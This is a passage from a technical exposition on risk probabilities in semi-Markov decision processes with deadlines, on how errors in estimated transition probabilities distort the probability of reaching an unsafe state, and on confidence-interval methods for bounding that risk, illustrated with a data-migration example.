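A computer can solve these equations on a grid of times, starting at t = 0 and working up, because each value depends only on values for shorter times. When the holding times do not fall on the grid, rounding them all down makes every arrival in U earlier and so gives an upper bound on h(s, t), while rounding them all up gives a lower bound. With exponential restorations and a one-minute grid, the bounds on the probability of losing the data within 20 minutes are 0.0028 and 0.0030.

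Another method starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to it. *Optimal Risk Probability for First Passage Models* (Guo and Huang, 2010) starts from 1 everywhere and proves that the results decrease to the true probability. If stopped early, this iteration overstates the risk, whereas the usual iteration from 0 understates it. After n rounds, the error is at most the probability that n moves occur within time t. If every stay in a state lasts at least a minute, 21 rounds therefore give the exact answer for a 20-minute deadline.

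### Why a deadline needs the whole distribution

The mean holding times were enough to find the expected length of a run without a deadline, and h did not depend on them. Once there is a deadline, two holding-time distributions with the same mean can give very different risks. The table compares restorations that take exactly 30 minutes with restorations that take exponentially distributed times with a mean of 30 minutes. It assumes that the data can be lost only at the end of a stay in D.

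| Probability of entering U, fast action from W | Exactly 30 minutes | Exponential, mean 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 minutes | 0 | 0.0028 |
| Within 45 minutes | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| Within 120 minutes | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| No deadline | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Whether fixed or exponential stays are safer depends on the deadline. With fixed stays, the data cannot be lost in the first 30 minutes. With exponential stays, almost half of all restorations end within 20 minutes, and some of those end in U. By 45 minutes, loss is more likely with fixed stays, because a fixed stay that began in the first 15 minutes must have ended, while an exponential one may still be going.

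The assumption about when losses occur matters just as much. If a restoration takes 30 minutes but the data can be lost at any moment during it, a run that has just entered D has a 0.068 chance of losing the data within 20 minutes. That chance is zero in the fixed model, where losses occur only at the end of the restoration.

The alarm on entering D is also less useful under exponential stays than under fixed ones. A technician who needs 20 minutes to respond always arrives in time under fixed stays, but under exponential stays arrives too late in about 45% of the runs that fail.

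As with a limit on steps, runs that are unfinished at a time limit can still reach the unsafe state. With fixed stays, after 20 minutes 82.1% of runs have finished, 9.7% are still in W and 8.2% are in D. No run has reached the unsafe state yet, so the full 0.0099 probability of reaching it comes from the unfinished runs, nine tenths of it from those in D.

When there is a deadline, we therefore need the probability of success as well as the probability of catastrophe. *Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles* (2025) uses the probability of reaching a target set within a given time and before entering a "cemetery" state. In the example, this probability is 0.821 at 20 minutes, even though the probability of catastrophe is 0.

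### Two meanings of "risk probability"

Huo and Wen divide the literature on controlled first passage into two groups. One optimises the expected cost or reward accumulated until the process enters a target set, and includes *First Passage Models for Denumerable Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Nonnegative Discounted Costs* (Huang and Guo, 2011). *Mean-Variance Optimality for Semi-Markov Decision Processes under First Passage Criteria* (Huang and Huang, 2017) also minimises the variance of the reward among policies with a prescribed mean.

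The other group of papers studies the probability that the cost or reward accumulated up to that time stays at or below a level λ. These papers call this the risk probability, but it is different from the probability of entering an unsafe set.

In Huo and Wen's insurance example, a company moves between a medium state and a profitable one until it goes bankrupt. The probability that it eventually goes bankrupt is 1 under every policy, but the risk probability, which is the chance that it earns no more than λ before then, depends on the policy.

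The two meanings are connected when the target is U and the cost is 1 per minute. The cost accumulated until first passage is then the time τ_U, and the risk probability is P(τ_U ≤ λ), the chance h(s, λ) of a catastrophe by time λ. Runs that end in G never enter U, so they have τ_U = ∞ and do not count toward this probability, provided that time keeps accumulating in G. As λ goes to infinity, the risk probability approaches h(s).

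Guo and Huang study this special case, in which the cost is elapsed time. The choice of target matters because, if the target were G and U together, the same formula would give the probability that the run has ended by time λ, whether in G or in U. An agent that minimised that probability would delay finishing the task.

The unsafe probability h also belongs to the first group, because it equals the expected cost when the target is the union of G and U and the only cost is 1, incurred on entering U.

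### The remaining time as part of the state

As with a limit on steps, the best action can depend on how much is left, so the state becomes the pair (s, λ), where λ is now the remaining time. Write v(s, λ) for the lowest achievable probability of entering U within that time. It satisfies the optimality equation

v(s, λ) = min over actions a of [ b_a(s, λ) + Σ ∫₀^λ Q_a(s, s′, dx) v(s′, λ − x) ].

If the level limits a cost that accrues at rate c in state s, a stay of length x in s reduces the level by cx instead of x. The level plays the same role as the accumulated cost in the cost-dependent policies described earlier, except that it decreases as cost accrues. *Risk-Sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (Bhabak and Saha, 2021) uses the increasing accumulated cost instead, adding it and the elapsed time to the state to minimise the expected utility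 of the total cost.

Guo and Huang prove that repeated application of the right-hand side, starting from 1, converges to v. They also prove that a policy that takes a minimising action for each pair (s, λ) is optimal if the process is certain to reach the target under every such policy. This condition fails in the running example, where most runs end in G and never reach U.

The assumption is unnecessary when the deadline is finite. Two solutions of the equation can differ by at most the probability that n moves fit into the remaining time, which goes to zero as n grows, so the solution is unique. The minimising policy attains it. The same argument rules out the false solutions that waiting created in the problem without a deadline, as long as waiting takes time.

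Guo and Huang show that, under their assumptions, the agent can ignore the remaining time without loss exactly when each state has one action that is best for every amount of remaining time. If the aim is only to avoid reaching U by the deadline, the careful action in W is always best in this sense, whatever the distribution of restoration times.

Their own example lacks the property. A machine can be in a good, medium or failed state, and in the good state the operator chooses between two actions whose holding times both average 12.5. One action has a uniform holding time between 0 and 25 and leads to failure with probability 0.55. The other has an exponential holding time and leads to failure with probability 0.50. With less than 21.36 time units left, the uniform action is better because very short stays are less common with it. Just above that point, the exponential action is better because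 some of its stays outlast the deadline.

Guo and Huang also report a switch back to the uniform action above 29.3, where the risk stays constant at 0.7742. This can't be right, because every move in the model leads to failure with probability at least one half, so the risk must approach 1 as the deadline gets later.

Huo and Wen's numerical results have a similar problem. They report that in the profitable state the insurance company should change policies once its income target reaches 48.3. But the policy they recommend above that level earns 0.1 per unit of time for 8.3 units on average, then leads to bankruptcy 30% of the time. The alternative earns 0.2 for 20 units and leads to bankruptcy 10% of the time, so it is better for every target. The cause may be one of their printed integration formulas, which leaves out the first interval and so understates the risk, especially for actions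 with short stays. The theorems don't depend on these figures, but the errors are a good reason to compute upper and lower bounds, as with the rounding method above.

### Catastrophes just after the deadline

Minimising h(s, λ) has a drawback similar to that of discounting. It counts a catastrophe in full up to the deadline but ignores any that happens later, even by a minute. If restorations take exactly 30 minutes and losses occur at the end, any action the agent takes in W with less than 31 minutes left has a measured risk of zero, whether it is the fast action or something far more reckless.

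This is acceptable if the danger ends at the deadline, for example because the records are no longer needed. If the run continues, the modeller can assign each unfinished run the unsafe probability of its state at the deadline. This is 0.0099 for W and 0.109 for D if the run continues with the fast action. The total is then the probability of catastrophe over the whole run.

### Excluding infinitely many moves in finite time

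All these results assume that only finitely many moves can occur in a finite time. This assumption can fail if stays keep getting shorter. For example, if successive stays average 1 minute, half a minute, a quarter of a minute and so on, their expected total is 2 minutes. The process then makes infinitely many moves in a finite time, and the model does not define what happens afterwards.

Guo and Huang exclude this by requiring constants δ > 0 and ε > 0 such that, in every state and under every action,

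P(the stay lasts at most δ) ≤ 1 − ε.

As Bhabak and Saha explain, this means that every stay exceeds δ with probability at least ε. A model with finitely many states and actions meets the condition unless some action always causes an immediate move. In the running example, where the stays are fixed, δ can be half a minute and ε can be 1.

Huo and Wen point out that when holding times are exponential, the condition requires the rates of leaving the states to be bounded. This rules out a queue in which each person waiting may leave independently, because the rate of leaving a state then grows with the length of the queue. They replace the condition with a weaker one based on a function w(s) ≥ 1 that measures the size of a state. For some constants c₀, b₀ and L₀, the expected rate of increase of w must be at most c₀w(s) + b₀, and the rate of leaving s must be at most L₀w(s). Moves may then become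 more frequent as the state grows, but the state cannot grow without limit in a finite time.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The optimality equation assumes that the agent knows both its state and the remaining level. A migration program may not detect that its backup has failed, and if repairs are billed later, it will not have an accurate total of its spending either.

*Finite-Horizon Partially Observable Semi-Markov Games with Risk Probability Criteria* (Wen, Xia and Yu, 2025) treats this case for two players, one trying to earn more than a target within a fixed period and the other trying to prevent it. Part of the state is hidden from both players, and because the reward may depend on that part, the remaining target is hidden too.

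Wen, Xia and Yu replace the two unknown quantities with a joint probability distribution over them, given what the players have observed. After each move, the players update the distribution using the holding time and the new visible state. The distribution must be joint because a program that has probably been in D for a long time has probably also spent more. Wen, Xia and Yu prove that, under a mild condition, the game has a unique value and each player has an optimal policy.

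The result covers reward over a fixed period, not first passage, so it does not directly give the probability of entering U. Using it also takes a lot of computation, because the state now includes a whole probability distribution. Even if only W and D were hidden and there were no cost to track, the agent would have to plan for every possible probability of being in D and every amount of remaining time.

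## How errors in estimated transition probabilities distort the answer

So far the transition probabilities have been given, but in practice they have to be estimated, usually by counting. The standard method, described in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026), divides the number of observed moves from s to s′ under an action by the number of times the agent took that action in s. Computing h with these frequencies in place of the true probabilities gives the plug-in estimate of h.

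Suppose a company tests the fast action on 100 migrations. The log records 990 steps in W, of which 100 led to G and 10 to D, and all ten attempts to restore the backup succeeded. The estimates of g and q are 0.101 and 0.0101, both within about 1% of the truth. But the estimate of r is zero, so the plug-in estimate of the unsafe probability is also zero. Ten restorations all succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so such a log is not unusual.

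### An exact formula for the error

Let primes mark the estimated model, so that h = Qh + b and h′ = Q′h′ + b′. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and then adding and subtracting Qh′, gives

h′ − h = Q(h′ − h) + (Q′ − Q)h′ + (b′ − b).

If every run ends in the true model, we can collect the terms in h′ − h on the left and multiply by N = (I − Q)⁻¹, the matrix of true expected visits:

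h′ − h = N[(Q′ − Q)h′ + (b′ − b)].

For each state, the bracket is the error from a single step, with the estimated risk h′ used for everything after that step. N multiplies that error by the expected number of visits to the state. In the company's log, h′ is zero in every state, so the only remaining error is −0.10 in the probability of moving from D to U. The expected number of visits to D is 0.099, so the error in the estimated risk is 0.099 × (−0.10) = −0.0099, equal in size to the entire true risk.

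The identity gives a bound if we measure the error in a row of the transition matrix by its total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, or the amount of probability in the wrong place. Because h′ lies between 0 and 1, the bracket can't exceed this amount. The error in h is therefore at most the expected number of steps times the largest row error. Under the fast action, a run lasts 10 steps on average, so a row error of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.01 in h, which is as large as the true value.

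The error can come very close to that limit. If 0.001 of probability is wrongly assigned to U instead of G in the row for W, and 0.001 to U instead of W in the row for D, the estimated risk is 0.0199, while the true risk is 0.0099.

An analyst does not know N, but the same algebra also gives h′ − h = N′[(Q′ − Q)h + (b′ − b)], where N′ holds the expected visits in the estimated model. If runs in the estimated model end, the error in h′ is therefore also at most the expected number of steps in that model times the largest row error. To use this bound, the analyst needs some limit on the row error.

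Errors in the mean length of a run grow faster. If v is the expected number of steps until the run ends, then v′ − v = N(Q′ − Q)v′. Because v′ is itself a number of steps, the possible error grows roughly with the square of the run length. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound of this form for errors in expected cost, 7ηV²/c, where η is the row error measured by the full sum of absolute differences, V is the largest expected cost in the estimated model and c is the smallest cost of a step. The bound holds only when ηV is at most 2c. In the example, with G and U merged into one target, it limits the error to 1.4 steps, while the identity above limits it to about 0.1.

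With discounting, the corresponding bound depends on 1/(1 − γ), which the analyst chooses. Without discounting, as Tarbouriech and colleagues point out, the length of the run is unknown and has to be estimated from the same data as the rest of the model. The estimated model may not contain any policy that is sure to finish. If testers try the careful action in W only ten times, there is a 59% chance that the program stays in W every time. In the plug-in model, the careful action then keeps the program in W forever, with no risk and no chance of finishing.

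### The same error in different places

A row error of 0.001 is more serious in some places than in others. The table shows the effect of moving 0.001 of probability in one row of the fast action's model.

| Misplaced probability of 0.001 | Estimated h(W) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| In W, from staying to U | 0.0196 | 0.0097 |
| In W, from staying to D | 0.0109 | 0.0010 |
| In W, from G to staying | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
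| In D, from W to U | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |

By the identity, the error in the answer is the product of the number of visits to the state, the misplaced probability, and the difference in estimated risk between the two destinations. The first misestimate has a large effect because the agent visits W often and U is far more dangerous than W. The last has a smaller effect because the agent is seldom in D, even though the two destinations differ just as much in risk.

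Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains*, study the same variation for the long-run share of time that a never-ending chain spends in each state. They find that a small error in the probability of a transition from i to j changes every share by a relative amount of at most about the error divided by the probability that the process, starting in i, reaches j before it returns to i. If a new migration starts as soon as the last one ends, these probabilities of reaching j from W are 0.001 for U, 0.01 for D and 0.1 for G. An error of 0.001 can then change the shares by up to about 100%, 10% and 1% respectively, in line with the first three rows of the table.

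*Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) considers the probability of reaching one set of states while avoiding another. For each uncertain row, it computes a condition number, which is the largest change in that probability per unit of error in the row when the error is small. The formula is the identity above with h in place of h′ inside the bracket. Su and Rosenblum tested the method on a protocol in which a new device on a network picks an address and sends four probes to check that no other device has it. When they raised the probability of losing each probe or its reply from 0.25 to 0.253, the method predicted that the probability of avoiding a clash would change by at most 0.000047. It actually changed by 0.000048, so the condition number gives a good approximation but not a guaranteed bound.

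Su and Rosenblum vary only the transitions that already have positive probability in the model. Under their method, misplacing 0.001 of probability in the row for W has an effect of no more than about 0.0011, because the riskiest destination in that row is D. If the modeller allows for a direct move from W to U, the figure is 0.0099, nine times as large. Such a sensitivity analysis can therefore show a small effect only because the modeller left out the most dangerous transition.

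### Absolute and relative error

The bound from the identity grows as runs get longer. In the slow process from earlier, each step has a 10⁻⁷ chance of catastrophe and the same chance of completion, so runs last five million steps on average. An error of 10⁻⁷ in the estimated chance of catastrophe therefore permits an error of up to 0.5 in h, and estimating that chance as zero would produce exactly that error.

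The answer is much less sensitive to relative errors. If both of the slow process's small probabilities are wrong by up to 10%, h stays between 0.45 and 0.55. In the running example, the odds of failure are qr/g = 0.01. Relative errors of up to 10% in q, r and g raise these odds by a factor of at most 1.1 × 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.34, or lower them by at most 26%.

This holds generally because of a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell, which *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses to study estimation error. A combination consists of one transition from each non-absorbing state to a different state, and the formula uses only the combinations that contain no loop. The weight of a combination is the product of its transition probabilities. Then h(s) is the total weight of the loop-free combinations that lead from s to U, divided by the total weight of all loop-free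 combinations.

In the example, the choices are G or D from W, and W or U from D. One of the four combinations is a loop, from W to D and back. The products for the other three are g(1 − r), gr and qr, which add up to g + qr. Only the combination with product qr leads from W to U, so h(W) = qr/(g + qr), as before.

Each product has one factor per non-absorbing state, and the formula contains no subtraction that could magnify a small error. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and there are n non-absorbing states, the numerator and the denominator each change by a factor of at most (1 + ε)ⁿ. The unsafe probability therefore changes by a factor of at most (1 + ε)²ⁿ, however many steps the run takes. For two non-absorbing states and ε = 0.10, the bound is 1.46.

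Chatterjee's theorem covers decision processes and games with more general objectives, and bounds the absolute difference by (1 + ε)^(2|S|) − 1, where |S| counts all the states. With four states and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.083, more than eight times the true risk of the fast action. This is too loose to certify a small risk, but the theorem shows that the error goes to zero as the estimates improve, as long as the estimated model has exactly the same possible transitions as the true one.

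Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, relax that condition by requiring small relative errors only for transitions that occur often enough in the long run. In one of their examples, the process returns to a central state every other step and occasionally visits a rare state in between. Adding a new transition out of the rare state makes the relative error infinite, but the long-run share of time spent in each state hardly changes because the process is seldom in the rare state. This weaker condition suits estimates from data, since a long enough log will give small relative errors for all the frequent transitions.

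Their theory is for chains that never end, so it applies to the example if a new migration starts after each entry into G or U. The threshold for "frequent" then depends on how often the process leaves its most isolated group of states. In the example, it leaves that group about as often as it enters U, which is once in 1,100 steps. The analyst can therefore ignore a hazard only if it is much rarer than entry into U.

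Solan and Vieille prove that if the relative errors in the frequent transitions are at most β, the probabilities of leaving a set through particular states change by less than 12βL, where L depends on the number of states. For four states, L is 424, so the bound is below 1 only if β is under 0.0002. The average length of a visit to a set can change by a factor of up to 32. These constants are too large for practical use, so the result is mainly useful for identifying which errors matter.

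Estimating the probability of a rare event with a small relative error takes many observations. For a relative standard error of 10%, the testers need about 900 observations of W to estimate g, 9,900 observations of W to estimate q, and 900 observations of D to estimate r. About 90 migrations provide enough observations for g, and about 1,000 provide enough for q. Estimating r takes about 9,100 migrations because a migration visits D only 0.099 times on average.

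### Hazards missing from the model

Relative error is meaningless for a transition whose estimated probability is zero but whose true probability is positive. Chatterjee gives the simplest case, a state that the process never leaves. If the true model gives that state any positive probability of moving to another, the process is certain to make that move eventually. In the example, an agent that waits in W forever has h = 0, but if each step of waiting carries a chance ε of losing the data, then h = 1. The identity still holds, because the agent visits W 1/ε times on average and each visit adds an error of ε, for a total of 1.

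The probability h of reaching an unsafe state before the task is finished can jump from 0 to 1 after an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities. Reducing the error in each estimated probability does not help without also knowing which transitions are possible.

If the run can finish, h, the probability of reaching an unsafe state first, rises steeply with the hazard's probability instead of jumping. Suppose a slow migration has a 0.001 chance of completion per step and the model contains no hazard. If the true process also has a 0.001 chance of losing the data at each step, h is 0.5 instead of 0. With the fast action, which has a 0.10 chance of completion per step, the same omission makes the model's h too low by only about 0.01. Tasks that take a long time to finish therefore need a much more thorough search for hazards missing from the model.

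No fixed amount of testing is guaranteed to reveal every possible transition. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, compare two environments in which the agent chooses between two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p per step, the other leads to a bad state with the same probability, and the environments differ only in which action is which. Until one of these transitions occurs, both environments produce the same data. The chance of seeing one in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 1% for p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000.

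From this they prove that no learning method can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many observations, unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met its objective. The objective "no data loss in the first 20 steps" meets this condition, but "no data loss ever" does not. The result applies when the learner knows nothing about the environment in advance, and fairly modest prior knowledge is enough to avoid it.

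It helps to know a lower limit on the probability that a run ends at each step. If that limit is c, a run lasts at most 1/c steps on average, and the error in h is at most the row error divided by c. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), earlier methods with guarantees for objectives without a time limit relied on knowing either which transitions are possible or the smallest positive transition probability. If the testers know that any real hazard in W has a probability of at least 0.001 per step, the chance that such a hazard causes no loss in 10,000 steps is at most about 1 in 22,000.

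Chatterjee considers it realistic to know which transitions are possible, because a system's designers usually know which variables each step can change. This argument is good for the transitions they intended but weaker for catastrophes, many of which happen through transitions that nobody designed, such as the exposure of records in the first section.

### Tests that record no catastrophe

Even when the modeller knows that D can lead to U, a test may produce no losses. In tests of 100 fast migrations each, the plug-in estimate of h is 0 in 37% of tests, 0.01 in 37%, and 0.02 or more in 26%. The estimate is right on average, but it cannot fall between 0 and 0.01. For the careful action, 100 migrations give an estimate of zero 67% of the time.

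If the estimate of h is zero, the expected loss hL is zero whatever the value of L, the conditional expected cost of a failed run becomes 0/0, and any limit on the risk is satisfied. The data do support an upper limit above zero, which a later section derives.

A Markov model does not by itself make up for the lack of data. If every test run starts in W, follows the same policy and continues to the end, the plug-in estimate of h(W) is the share of runs that failed. This can be checked in the running example, where q′r′ is the number of losses divided by the number of steps in W, and g′ is the number of completions divided by the same number.

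The model becomes useful when the testers can collect data on one state separately. They could break 1,000 backups on purpose and count how many restorations lose the data, which would give r with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Combining this estimate with those of g and q from the 100 migrations would reduce the standard error of h from about 100% of its value to about a third. This assumes that deliberately broken backups behave like those that fail on their own.

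### The cost of failed runs

Having few failures also makes the conditional cost of failure hard to estimate, since a test of 1,000 fast migrations yields only about ten failed runs. The number of steps has a standard deviation of about 9.5 in both failed and successful runs, so the standard error of the average is about 3 steps for the failed runs and 0.3 steps for the successful ones.

Fitting the model to the successful runs as well can reduce this error. Under the Markov assumption, successful and failed runs make the same expected number of visits to W, so all 1,000 migrations provide evidence about that part of a failed run. If losses happen mostly in unusually large migrations, the assumption is wrong and the model's figure for failed runs will be too low. Ten failed runs may be too few to reveal the problem.

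Successful runs contain no information about the damage done by a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a loss costs 1,000 with probability 0.9 and 41,000 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 5,000. Among ten failures, there is a 35% chance that none costs 41,000. The company would then estimate the mean loss at 1,000, a fifth of the true value, even if its estimate of h were perfect.

With ten observed failures, the standard error of the mean loss L is about 3,800, or 76% of its value, compared with about 32% for the failure probability h. The severity of a catastrophe can therefore be even harder to estimate than its probability, and both errors affect the estimate of the expected loss hL.

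### Errors that reverse a choice

An error in r can't change which action is safer, because the odds of failure, qr/g, contain the same r for both actions.

But r does determine whether the extra safety is worth the extra time. If the company estimates r as 0.05 instead of 0.10, its figures for h become 1/201 and 1/501, and the mean lengths hardly change. The loss at which the two actions are equally good rises from 1,683 to about 3,340 steps.

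| Expected total cost when a catastrophe costs 2,500 | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated, with r = 0.05 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| True, with r = 0.10 | 34.8 | 29.9 |

The company would choose the fast action, even though the careful one is better by almost five steps per migration. An error of this size is common. After twenty visits to D, which take about 200 migrations, the estimate of r is 0.05 or less with probability 0.39.

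A limit on the risk gives no protection, because the company uses the same estimate to check whether an action meets it. With r = 0.05, the fast action has an estimated unsafe probability of 0.00498 and so passes a limit of 0.005, but its true unsafe probability is almost twice that limit.

Chatterjee gives a general guarantee that a policy chosen using estimated probabilities will be nearly optimal. In the running example, for the policy with the lowest estimated risk to be within 0.005 of the true minimum risk, the guarantee requires every transition probability to be accurate to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The example needs far less accuracy, because the careful action is safer whenever its ratio q/g is the lower of the two, and the true ratios are 0.04 and 0.10. An analyst can usually learn more by changing each estimate until the decision changes, then checking whether the data rule out that value.

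### Why the selected policy looks too safe

Using the estimates to choose a policy introduces a further bias. Suppose a company has ten versions of its migration program, each with a true probability of 1/101 of reaching an unsafe state. It tests each version on 100 migrations and selects the one with the lowest estimated risk. With probability 0.99, at least one version records no losses, and the company reports a risk of zero for a program whose true risk is 1/101.

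Each of the ten estimates is right on average, but the lowest of them is too low on average, because selecting it favours versions whose risk the tests underestimated. In general, the average of the lowest estimate is never higher than the lowest of the individual averages, and is usually lower.

Selection also does little to find the better version. If one of the ten versions has a true risk of 1/251 and the company breaks ties at random, it selects that version only about 18% of the time, compared with 10% if it picked without any tests.

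The problem is greater in an MDP because the optimiser chooses an action in every state. Two actions in each of 20 states give about a million stationary deterministic policies to compare. The errors can also reinforce each other. If the data make one state look safer than it is, the optimiser favours actions that lead there, so the selected policy visits that state more often than a policy chosen without the data would.

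The optimiser also tends to choose actions that the testers have seldom tried. Suppose the program has a third action in W that copies the records in bulk, with a 0.20 chance of finishing and a 0.01 chance of losing the data at each step. Its true unsafe probability is 0.048. If the testers have tried it 50 times, there is a 61% chance that they saw no loss. In that case, the optimiser would choose bulk copying over a fast action with 10,000 recorded steps, because bulk copying would appear quicker and free of risk.

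Testing the selected policy on new data removes the bias, since the new results played no part in the selection. In the example with ten identical versions, a second test of the chosen one would give an estimate of 0.0099 on average. But the correction works only once. If the company responds to a bad result by modifying the program and testing again until it sees no losses, it is again selecting the lowest estimate. The alternative is to compute bounds that hold for all the policies at the same time, so they remain valid whichever policy the optimiser selects.

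## Computing bounds that allow for estimation error

Treating observed frequencies as exact can produce an estimated risk of zero for a program that sometimes loses data. The usual remedy is to compute a range for the unsafe probability h that allows for errors in the estimates. An interval MDP specifies each transition probability only as an interval. If every interval contains the true transition probability, h lies between the lowest and highest values that the intervals allow.

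The method comes from statistical model checking, which estimates the properties of a system from sampled runs and attaches a guarantee to the result. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. For each state and action, count how often the agent took the action and how often each next state followed.
2. Choose an allowed error δ, such as 0.05, and divide it among the unknown transition probabilities.
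3. Turn each count into a confidence interval, using that transition's share of δ.
4. Build the interval MDP from these intervals.
5. Compute the robust value, the worst value over all transition probabilities that the intervals allow.
6. Report the robust value with the confidence level 1 − δ.

The chance that an interval misses the true probability is at most its share of δ, so the chance that at least one interval misses is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the procedure returns a correct bound in at least 95% of repetitions with new data. The confidence level refers to these repetitions and is not the probability that h lies in the range computed from one data set.

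### Which confidence interval to use

Suppose the agent has taken an action n times and moved to a particular next state k of those times. Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is now the share of the allowed error for this one interval. For a half-width of 0.001 at 99% confidence, n must be ln(200)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 2.65 million. Under the fast action, collecting that many steps in W would take about 270,000 migrations, and collecting that many in D would take 27 million.

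The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer moves would occur with probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the probability at which k or more would. When the observed frequency is near zero, this interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's. The standard deviation of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half, and Hoeffding's interval is always wide enough for that case, regardless of the data. At p = 0.01 the variance is 25 times smaller than at one half. For a half-width of 0.001 at 99% confidence, Clopper-Pearson needs about 67,000 observations if the observed frequency is 0.01, forty times fewer than Hoeffding.

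Clopper-Pearson also needs fewer observations than Hoeffding's formula for probabilities in the middle of the range. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that Hoeffding's formula needs 18,445 observations and Clopper-Pearson at most 9,701.

The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is unreliable for rare events. There is a 37% chance that the backup never fails in 100 steps in W under the fast action. When that happens, the textbook interval for q has zero width, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true q only about 63% of the time. Budde and colleagues found eight tools that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, and three of them used an interval without a guarantee by default.

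Meggendorfer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction. Budde and colleagues, who include all three of them, later listed this interval as unsound because, at high confidence levels, it too often excludes the true probability when that probability is close to 0 or 1. The probabilities of catastrophes fall in that range, so the Clopper-Pearson interval is the better choice here.

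Dividing δ among many transitions only modestly increases the number of observations needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Splitting a δ of 1% equally among 1,000 transitions, for example, multiplies the number that Hoeffding's inequality requires for each transition by 2.3.

### Robust value iteration

For the fast action in the running example, suppose we estimate from the data that g lies in [0.09, 0.11], q in [0.005, 0.015] and r in [0.05, 0.20]. The probability of staying in W, 1 − g − q, then lies in [0.875, 0.905], and the probability of returning from D to W lies in [0.80, 0.95].

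The robust version of the equation for h is

h(s) = min over actions a of [ max over the allowed P of Σ P(s′) h(s′) ],

where h is 1 in U and 0 in G, and P ranges over the next-state distributions that the intervals for s and a allow. Robust value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from 0.

We can compute the inner maximum by giving every next state its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability in decreasing order of current h, filling each state to its upper limit before moving to the next. From W, the lower limits add up to 0.97, which leaves 0.03 to assign.

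| Next state from W | Lower limit | Added | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| W | 0.875 | 0.020 | 0.895 |
| G | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The lower limits from D add up to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 all goes to U, which raises r to 0.20. Repeating the update gives h(W) = 0.003, then 0.0057, and converges to 0.003/0.093 ≈ 0.032.

The lower bound assigns the remaining probability to the safest next states first. This gives g = 0.11, q = 0.005 and r = 0.05, so the bound is 0.00025/0.11025 = 0.0023. The unsafe probability under the fast action therefore lies between 0.0023 and 0.032.

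Stopping the iteration early would again give a figure that is too low. We can avoid this with a certificate, here the values 0.033 for W and 0.227 for D. With these values, the worst case from W is 0.015 × 0.227 + 0.895 × 0.033 = 0.0329, and from D it is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.033 = 0.2264. Neither result exceeds the value assumed for its state, so h(W) is at most 0.033 for every set of probabilities in the intervals.

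The two bounds differ by a factor of 14, mostly because the limits on r differ by a factor of four. If the testers broke 1,000 backups on purpose and 100 of them led to data loss, r would lie between about 0.08 and 0.125, and the range for h would shrink to 0.0036–0.020.

When the agent can choose among several actions, the same intervals give bounds for every policy at once. An action that testers have seldom tried has wide intervals and so a high robust risk. Minimising the robust value discourages such actions, whereas minimising the plug-in estimate often favours them.

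### Counting failed runs instead

An interval MDP does not always make the best use of the data. Suppose 1,000 fast migrations produced 9,900 steps in W, of which 990 led to G and 99 to D, and 10 of the 99 visits to D ended in data loss. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among g, q and r gives the following intervals.

| | Estimate | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.100 | 0.084–0.116 | 0.093–0.107 |
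| q | 0.010 | 0–0.026 | 0.0078–0.0127 |
| r | 0.101 | 0–0.257 | 0.042–0.196 |
| h from W | 0.010 | 0–0.072 | 0.0030–0.026 |

But ten of the 1,000 runs failed, and a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that proportion alone is 0.0048–0.018. The interval MDP gives a wider range because it allows for the estimates of g, q and r all being wrong in the worst direction at once, which is unlikely.

Counting failed runs is therefore simpler and more precise for a single policy that testers have run to the end many times. The interval MDP is useful when the company wants to assess policies it has not tested, choose among many policies, or combine data from separate tests of W and D.

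Treating several transitions as one can recover part of the lost precision. If a state has only one predecessor, Meggendorfer and colleagues estimate the probability of going from that predecessor through the state to each later state. Under the fast action, the data contain 10 passages from W through D to U in 9,900 steps from W. Estimating the probability of this passage, qr, directly and splitting δ between it and g narrows the range for h to 0.0040–0.021.

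### Sample savings from ignoring irrelevant transitions

Meggendorfer and colleagues tested their improvements on standard benchmark models against a baseline that used Hoeffding intervals and divided δ equally. When every transition had to reach the same precision, Clopper-Pearson intervals reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.28 on average. This figure understates the advantage of Clopper-Pearson intervals for rare events, because the calculation assumed the worst case, a frequency of one half.

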